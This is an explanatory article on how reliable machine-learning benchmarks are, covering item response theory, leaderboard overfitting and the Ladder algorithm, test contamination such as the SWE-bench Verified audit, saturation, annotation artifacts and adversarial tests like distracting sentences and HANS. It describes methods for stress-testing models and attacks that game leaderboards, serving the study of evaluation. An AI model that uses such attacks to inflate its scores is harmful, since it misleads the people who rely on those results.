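The bootstrap is a poor way to calculate such ranges when systems are truly equal. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap ranges contained all of a model's true ranks only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for ranges from paired tests. This is probably because if one of two equal systems happens to score higher on the original test, it will also tend to score higher in samples drawn from that test. Sarkar's figures for the top two models may therefore overstate the certainty, if anything.

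### Item response theory

An ordinary accuracy score counts every item equally. But *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) pointed out that items every system gets right or every system gets wrong don't help rank the systems. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the systems' skill and the items' properties together.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, give the probability that system $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

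$$p_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_i}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the system's skill and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. If $\gamma_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are both 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from Chatbot Arena with an item in place of the opponent. A system with skill 2 then has a 73 percent chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly, and a 27 percent chance for an item of difficulty 3. The *discrimination* $\gamma_i$ describes how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Raising it to 3 changes those chances to 95 and 5 percent. The *feasibility* $\lambda_i$ caps the chance of success on flawed items. If it is 0.6, even a perfect system has only a 60 percent chance of matching the answer key.

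A program finds the values that best explain which systems got which items right. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for 161 systems and 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the reading test. They ranked the systems on two samples of questions, and the two rankings agreed more closely when based on estimated skill than when based on accuracy. The improvement was modest, and greatest for small samples.

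The method also helps find mistakes in the gold standard. An item has negative discrimination when weaker systems are more likely than stronger ones to get it right, which suggests that the item is flawed. The question with the lowest discrimination asked why demand for rentals had fallen, and the official answer was that demand for better housing had risen. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions and found that those with negative discrimination were much more often flawed, although the three people who judged them agreed only modestly.

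Fitting the model requires each system's answer to each item, which often only the organisers have. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that collects such records from many benchmarks. The paper also fits a simple version of the model to three of these benchmarks. Once the items' properties are known, a much shorter test may be enough. According to *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), researchers have used item response theory to pick as few as 100 examples that reproduce a full benchmark's ranking.

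A shorter test saves money, but if it aims to reproduce the original ranking, it can't settle a close contest because it also aims to reproduce any lead that was due to luck. Separating the leaders requires new items of the right difficulty. For items without flaws, the information an item gives about a system is $\gamma_i^2\,p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$, which is greatest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. At equal discrimination, a question that the leaders answer correctly half the time gives about five times as much information about them as one they answer correctly 95 percent of the time.

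## Does a test wear out when everyone keeps using it?

A test set that is large enough to separate two systems can still lose its value with use. Researchers may gradually fit their systems to its items, because they keep whatever scores well on them (*adaptive overfitting*). The questions or answers may get into a model's training data (*contamination*). Scores may also get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best systems (*saturation*). A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

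### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and an entrant submits 100 sheets of random guesses. By chance, a typical sheet scores about 1.3 points above or below 50 percent. The entrant flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, which raises the average score of the 100 sheets to about 51.3 percent. The entrant then submits a new sheet with the most common answer to each question. This sheet scores about 60 percent on the leaderboard, but the same method would score about 50 percent on new questions because the guesses were random.

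For $k$ sheets and $n$ questions, the gain is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. If the entrant had simply kept the luckiest of the 100 sheets, it would have scored about 54 percent. The other six points come from combining what all the scores gave away.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version of this attack that discards the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 57 percent in the example. They simulated it on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard. With more random submissions, the combined answers scored higher on those 4,000 labels but stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

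Hardly anyone develops a system this way, but a researcher who tries 100 variants and combines the features of those that scored well is using the same kind of information, perhaps without realising it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, reveals less about each submission. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it still shows the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. In the random-guessing attack, most submissions would produce no new information.

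The guarantee concerns the gap between the best score on display and the true accuracy of the best system submitted so far. With a suitable margin, this gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however cleverly the entrant uses earlier results. The proof relies on the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. If the margin is 0.01, for example, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, so there is a limit to what anyone can learn from it, even after a million submissions.

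The guarantee is mainly about how slowly the expression grows with the number of submissions. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the expression is already 0.23, too large to be of practical use. A million submissions would raise it only to 0.27, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard that many could reveal every answer.

Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own, using a paired comparison with the previous best submission. They reran a contest on judging the quality of photographs, with 1,785 submissions, and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. (There had been little overfitting in that contest to begin with.)

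*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. An entrant can also open several accounts, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

If adaptive overfitting were common, systems that did well on a heavily used test should score lower on fresh data of the same kind. The newest systems should show the largest drops, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

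Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. For the smaller CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

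But the order of the models hardly changed, and newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Adaptive overfitting would have made the gains smaller on the new tests than on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues suspect that the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but they differed in how readily crowd workers had agreed that an image showed the object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match the original most closely, 3.2 points lower on the next, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the clearest images. The experiment can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy on the new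 images by about the same amount, but that would not have affected the ranking.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. During the contest, entrants see only their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, the most popular of which had more than 35,000 submissions. In all but five of the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average public and private scores were within about two points of each other, and the differences went in both directions. Of the five exceptions, one had a split that wasn't random and the others had very little test data. (One of them used brain recordings from only seven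 people.)

The top 10 percent of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting. They also question whether limiting the use of test sets makes results more reliable. They can't really test this with their data, because Kaggle was already limiting how often people could submit.

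A single team can overfit to a public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team, which said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. Organisers of a document search leaderboard also tested its entries on 45 extra queries that didn't count towards the public ranking. According to *MS MARCO* (2021), the top system's expected rank on these queries was third or fourth, depending on the metric. With so few queries, the drop may just be noise.

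### The SQuAD replication

For language, the best evidence comes from the reading test SQuAD. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure on Wikipedia articles not in the original training or development data. They also made three test sets from other kinds of text, and ran more than 100 leaderboard systems exactly as submitted. For comparison, some of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

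| New test set | Average drop for systems (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the top system, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3 but remained first. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The best systems did lose more than some older ones (2.7 points for XLNet against 0.7 for a version of BiDAF that ranked 85th), which points slightly toward overfitting. However, people also lost 2.7 points, so the new questions were probably a little harder to answer in the expected form.

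Three systems scored much better on SQuAD's public development set than on its hidden test set. Their developers had trained them directly on the development set. The other systems scored about the same on both sets, even though researchers had constantly used the development set to choose between versions.

The larger drops came instead from the change in text. Systems that had learned from Wikipedia did much worse on product reviews, while people did almost as well as before. Rankings held up fairly well here too, but not perfectly, with XLNet coming fifth on Amazon reviews. A SQuAD score was therefore a reliable guide to a system's accuracy on new SQuAD questions, but a poor one for other kinds of text.

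### Why overfitting has been mild

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unintentionally behave like the Ladder. If they ignore scores that don't clearly beat the record, they learn little from them.

Another reason is that competing systems share many of their errors, which also limits the inflation of winning scores in a contest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

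Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could reliably test on the 50,000 images. With 95 percent probability, about 257,000 models of typical accuracy would all score within one point of their true accuracy, as long as nobody chose the models based on earlier scores. Accounting for similarity between the models raised this number about fourfold.

Ordinary development also gives researchers much less freedom than the random answer sheets did. They choose a few settings, and the training data determines the rest of the system. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested how much harm someone could do by choosing those settings on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three tasks from GLUE. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings and compared the one that did best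 on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test data.

On CIFAR-10, choosing settings on the test data gained nothing in 48 percent of runs, nearly always because choosing without the test data led to the same combination. On MRPC, GLUE's small paraphrase task, it gained nothing in only 13 percent. The average gain was usually smaller than the normal variation between runs, and rankings barely changed when everyone chose settings on the test data. Fregonara and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the practice openly. Their results are reassuring about rankings only if everyone does it, because a gain about as large as the variation between runs can easily decide first place if only one team cheats.

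All this evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue that it may not apply to leaderboards that report many scores. A system can then be the best at mathematics, at reading, or by some weighted average, and each of these records reveals something about the test items. They proved that, in the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until the Ladder's advantage is gone.

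Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. The leaderboard revealed a router's separate scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 percent of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. This fell to 49 percent when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall average. Like the random answer sheets, the attack was deliberate, and it used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

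### Contamination

A model can get an inflated score, even without feedback from a leaderboard, if its training data included the test. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies train language models on text and code from the web, where people also publish datasets, discuss the questions and post solutions. It affects models unequally because their training data differs, so it can distort a ranking more easily than an error that all the models share.

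Researchers can search the training data for test questions if they have access to it. Otherwise, they can prompt a model to complete a question or recite its answer. Dhar and colleagues also mention a test that compares the questions' published order with a shuffled one. A model trained on the benchmark's file should assign a higher probability to the published order, and there is no other obvious reason why it would. All these methods can miss questions that were paraphrased or translated. Even when researchers find test questions in the training data, it's hard to tell how many of the model's correct answers came from memory.

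Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The study compared a model's performance on the problems most similar to its training data with its performance on those least similar, and found differences of 32 to 62.5 percent. Some of that difference may be due to difficulty rather than prior exposure, because a problem that resembles many others on the web is probably also easier.

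### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task gives the model a reported bug or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before programmers addressed it. The model writes a change, and a program checks it with tests the model can't see. Many tasks turned out to be unclear or unfair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test, and companies soon quoted scores on it in nearly every major model launch.

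OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the preceding six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the instructions. In others, the tests checked for changes that the instructions did not include.

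That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, so there was little room left above 80.9. But some models did pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a new parameter that the instructions didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

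To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini repeated parts of one task's description and solution when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of them.

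The statement provides convincing evidence of contamination in models from three companies. But it includes only selected examples and doesn't count the contaminated tasks for each model, so nobody can use it to correct the published scores or determine whether the ranking was wrong.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI audited it too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3 percent must therefore have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. It could do so because some tests accepted incomplete solutions, though it may also have memorised some answers. Ganhotra notes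 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch in April had included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on this benchmark.

### Saturation

A benchmark can also become useless because systems have learned to do the task it tests. This is good news if the test was sound, but researchers then need another way to compare the best systems. GLUE reached that point in little more than a year. Ott and colleagues described such plateaus in scores in 2022 but gave no numerical rule for deciding when a benchmark is saturated.

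Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose one and apply it to 60 language benchmarks, most of which developers had used repeatedly in their own reports. They compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. If the top five are very close, $S$ is near 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated ($S$ of at least 0.7). The share was 43 percent for benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent for those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Many benchmarks apparently stop separating the leaders while they are still new.

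The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep a few huge test sets from dominating the results, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 88. Calculated as if the test had 100 items, $S$ is about 0.8 and the benchmark is classified as highly saturated. With the usual standard error, $S$ is practically zero, because a two-point lead on 10,000 items is quite clear. Changing this setting moved more than four fifths of the benchmarks into a different category, though it mostly preserved their order from least to most saturated. The index also doesn't require high scores, so a test can count as saturated when the leading models are all equally bad at it.

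Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to show much.

### Hidden tests, submission limits and new questions

Hidden answers make it harder to train on the test, and a second hidden set, like Kaggle's, exposes anyone who has fitted a system to the first. Neither stops honest progress from saturating a benchmark. Tests of commercial models are also harder to keep hidden, because the questions usually have to go to the developer's computers. OpenAI recommends protecting published test files with passwords and adding *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that help developers find the files and remove them from training data. These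 measures depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI also favours tests that experts write privately, which are expensive. If a company keeps such a test to itself, outsiders can't check the score. Ganhotra wants every published result to come with a record of how people audited the test and looked for leaks.

Submission limits reduce adaptive overfitting. In the example with random answer sheets, submitting five sheets instead of 100 would have cut the gain from ten points to about two. But the limits can't help with contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers needs only one attempt.

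Replacing the questions regularly addresses both problems and lets organisers make the test harder as systems improve. LiveCodeBench, for instance, records when each of its programming problems was published, so that researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training data ends. Contest series such as SemEval have long used new data every year. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable. Recht and colleagues tried hard to copy ImageNet, and the average score still changed by 12 points, so a lower score on this year's questions may only mean that the questions are harder. To compare systems across rounds, organisers have to rerun the old ones on the new test, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn its model.

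Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, relied on people to keep the test difficult. Volunteers and paid workers wrote examples to fool a current model, other people checked the answers, and the examples that passed went into the next round of training and testing. Akhtar and colleagues think this kind of design resists saturation, but their evidence is only qualitative. Examples written to fool one model may also be unusually hard for that model and similar ones, which makes comparisons with other models less fair. MLCommons, an industry consortium, later took over the platform. Dynabench did not replace fixed test sets, and companies were still quoting scores on them in their model launches in 2026.

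## Does a high score show the ability the test is named after?

SQuAD's top systems also did well on new questions of the same kind, but that doesn't show that they could read. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't check a personality test by observing personality directly.

The SQuAD paper defined reading comprehension as the ability to read text and then answer questions about it. SQuAD measures that ability almost by definition, but most people would expect comprehension to include more. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a reader of a story should at least know where everything is, in what order things happen, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In the paper's example, a dog called Rover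 runs out of the door, feels the rain and runs back inside. Any reader knows that Rover went in to avoid getting wet, though this isn't stated in the story.

SQuAD can't include a question about Rover's motive, because every answer has to be a stretch of text from the passage. Crowd workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. Dunietz and colleagues think that people in this position write simple questions and never ask about what seems obvious. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of the questions and found that only 13.6 percent required combining several sentences. A system could answer most of the rest by finding the one sentence that resembled the question and picking out a phrase of the right kind. Dunietz and colleagues accept that this may be enough for a chatbot that looks things up in product manuals, but they doubt it is enough for one that has to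 compare a client's story with the law.

### Distracting sentences

A system that only looks for a sentence similar to the question should be easy to mislead with one that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote a program to produce such sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a false answer of roughly the right type, "Central Park", to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The program added the sentence to the end of the passage.

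Jia and Liang tried this on 1,000 questions and 16 published systems. In the main version, the program tested up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the system's score the most. In a milder version, it added one approved sentence at random.

| Average F1 | Original passage | One random sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
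| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The best-known result is the fall from 75.4 to 36.4, but the version with one random sentence gives a fairer comparison. The main version counts only the worst answer, and anyone who answers five versions of a question will probably get at least one wrong. With one random sentence, people lost about three points, while the systems lost 29, falling to 46.6 (the average of the 16 separate scores in the paper).

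Systems can learn to resist this trick. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained a 110-million-parameter model partly on passages with such sentences. It got 89.9 percent of answers exactly right on the distracting passages and 90.7 percent on ordinary ones. That doesn't mean it would resist a different trick. Much larger models have also had trouble with subtler distractions. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points on multi-step questions when the passages included four extra paragraphs supporting a plausible wrong answer.

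### Guessing entailment without the premise

Researchers made a more awkward discovery about tests of *entailment*. In these tests, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (or MNLI, which is also part of GLUE), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

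Nobody should be able to choose the label in natural language inference without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypotheses to a simple program that registers which words and word pairs occur, and trained it to predict the label. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI and 53.9 and 52.3 percent right on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label gets 34.3 percent on SNLI and about 35 percent on MultiNLI.

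The crowd workers had left clues, known as annotation artifacts. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how strongly each word went with each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The value is zero if a word is equally common under every label. It is high for "nobody" and "sleeping" under contradiction, since denying something is a quick way to contradict it and a sleeping person isn't doing whatever the premise describes. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises were about dogs. Workers replaced a dog with an "animal" and a beach with "outdoors" for entailment, and added a reason or purpose for neutral. Some of this may come from the instructions, whose only example had two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis in that example mentioned animals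 outdoors, and the neutral one said the dogs were running to catch a stick.

These results show that a program could score well by using the clues, but not that the leading systems did so. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which the program had got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5 percent on SNLI as a whole, 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones, so it probably relied on the clues to some extent. But 72.7 percent is more than twice the score expected from guessing, on items where the clues tend to point to the wrong answer. The system must also have been comparing the two sentences, and the claim that such systems "rely heavily" on artifacts seems a little too strong.

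Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports results for a BERT model trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses. Tested without premises, it got 72 percent right on SNLI and 88 percent right on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns as the workers', but more consistently.

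Some dataset makers now check for such clues before publishing. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment test about Southeast Asian cultures, two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21 and 29 without the premise, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. This is reassuring, but the makers probably only prompted these models, which would make the check weaker than the one from 2018, because a model that has never trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn such clues from it.

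### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both sentences. They suspected that systems answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeated words from the premise, and they wrote a test, HANS, on which anyone who did this would fail. It covers three versions of the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
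|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Same words in a row | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete clause from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 examples from templates for each version of the shortcut. In half of them the hypothesis did follow, so the shortcut gave the right answer. They trained four systems on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84 percent on MultiNLI's own test. The systems were nearly always right on the examples where the shortcut worked, but mostly scored below 10 percent where it failed, while random guessing would score 50 percent. BERT got every example wrong in which the subject and object had changed places.

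The sentences are odd, and crowd workers got only 76 percent right overall, but three linguists who didn't know the test got 97 percent. The workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed or not (75 and 77 percent), so their errors didn't come from the shortcut.

A low score on HANS doesn't prove that BERT couldn't tell subject from object, and other tests suggested that it could. MultiNLI did little to discourage the first shortcut, which worked in 2,158 training examples and failed in only 261. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise that could give the answer away. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, three of the four systems did very well on HANS. The fourth, which ignored word order by design, failed only where word order mattered. When they left some kinds of sentence out of the added examples, BERT still handled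 some of the missing kinds. But if the only passive premises in those examples had hypotheses that didn't follow, BERT got every passive with a valid hypothesis wrong, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

BERT's failure is easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), a newly trained copy scored 84.6 percent on MultiNLI and 9.5 percent on HANS examples with the same words and no entailment. Newer language models are a different case, because people usually prompt them without training them on MultiNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests three of them by removing all the nouns, or all the verbs, from entailment items. It reports the share of above-chance performance that survives,

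$$R = \frac{a_{\text{damaged}} - c}{a_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from chance. RTE, in the table, is a smaller entailment test from GLUE, and people wrote ANLI's items specifically to fool models.

| | MultiNLI accuracy | R without nouns | RTE accuracy | R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 87.8% | 72% | 70.8% | 19% | 56.1% | 24% |
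| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 80.1% | 48% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 88.5% | 37% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 85.6% | 17% | 63.6% | 23% |

GPT-4o still gets about 60 percent of MultiNLI right when there is no way to tell who or what the sentences are about. Some of this success is legitimate, since a verb or a "not" can be real evidence. A model may also recognise an item from its training data by the words that remain. On MultiNLI, all three newer models lose more accuracy than RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, which is consistent with their having learned less about that dataset's patterns. On RTE, however, two of them lose less than RoBERTa. None of the three was among the strongest models by the time of the experiment, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest models would perform.

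### Can any dataset measure general ability?

These experiments found faults in particular tests, which better tests might avoid. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that for some claims no test could be good enough. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

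Raji and colleagues begin with how people present a few famous benchmarks. GLUE's makers called it a step towards general-purpose language understanding, and when a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this a milestone "toward general AI". Raji and colleagues argue that anyone designing a test to support such claims should choose its tasks systematically, from a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's makers instead asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks barely test understanding of what speakers imply without saying it.

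More careful selection would not satisfy Raji and colleagues, because every dataset also reflects where its material came from. GLUE is in English. In ImageNet, a comparable benchmark for images, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Understanding language also requires knowledge of the world, which has no limits, and a sense of what the other person has in mind, which they think text alone cannot test thoroughly. They conclude that a finite dataset can't represent general ability and that expanding it won't help. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they recommend methods such as sets of items that each test one known difficulty, error analysis, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

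The argument's weakest premise is that datasets are finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, and an opinion poll only a thousand people, yet both support wider conclusions because someone has defined the wider set and sampled from it sensibly. Nobody has done that for "language understanding", so the complaint that the tasks are arbitrary is the stronger part of the argument.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) offers a statistical reply, returning to the original idea in psychology that several imperfect tests can together provide evidence of an ability that none of them captures. If models' scores on different mathematics benchmarks rise and fall together (*convergent validity*) and are less closely related to scores on tests of other things (*discriminant validity*), the benchmarks probably have some mathematical ability in common. This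 would answer the objection that one dataset is too narrow. The second condition is harder to meet because bigger models tend to do better at everything, which makes scores on unrelated tests rise together too. The method also cannot detect an ability that all the tests leave out.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Samuel Bowman helped to create SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and was also one of the researchers who found the artifacts in SNLI. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, call benchmarking in their field broken, but they want to repair it. They set four conditions and believe that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all of them:

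- If one system clearly beats another, it should actually be better at the task. The items have to cover the full range of relevant language and be free enough of artifacts that shortcuts can't produce near-human scores.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous. Does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"? Most Americans would say no, but some officials have ruled otherwise.
- The test should be big enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter. Going from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of errors as going from 80 to 81, but takes about a hundred times as much data to detect.
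- The benchmark should not favour systems with harmful social biases. Bowman and Dahl suggest extra tests for bias alongside the main score. SuperGLUE already required one, but most papers left out the result.

They admit that they know of no simple way to check the first condition. Every source of items has drawbacks. Pairs of sentences for an entailment test don't occur naturally, experts write about the phenomena they already study, and crowd workers write too many easy, repetitive items. They suggest combining crowd workers with experts, who could fill gaps and pay bonuses for avoiding overused words. The size of a test depends on funding. They estimate that 500,000 entailment examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, compared with the more than $10 million that GPT-3 reportedly cost.

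Bowman and Dahl argued mainly against researchers who wanted to replace ordinary test sets with examples chosen because a current model gets them wrong, as Dynabench did. They reply that such examples are sure to be hard for that model but need not represent the task. Anything the model already does well disappears from the test, even if it is an essential part of the skill. A new system can then rank first by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test has no items that would reveal the new ones. Its developers could do this deliberately, for instance by avoiding the data that the old model learned from. Bowman and Dahl would allow periodic contests in which people try to fool each system separately, alongside an ordinary benchmark.

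They agree with Raji and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups want a benchmark to test a specific task on a specific kind of text, but they disagree about whether a good enough collection of such tests would show anything about understanding in general.

### Superhuman scores

By 2023, the human score ranked 23rd on GLUE's leaderboard and eighth on SuperGLUE's. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) investigated where the human scores came from. The table gives some of SuperGLUE's human scores, with the best result among the five leading systems.

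| Task | Items people answered | How their answers counted | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 100, about 3% of the test | majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
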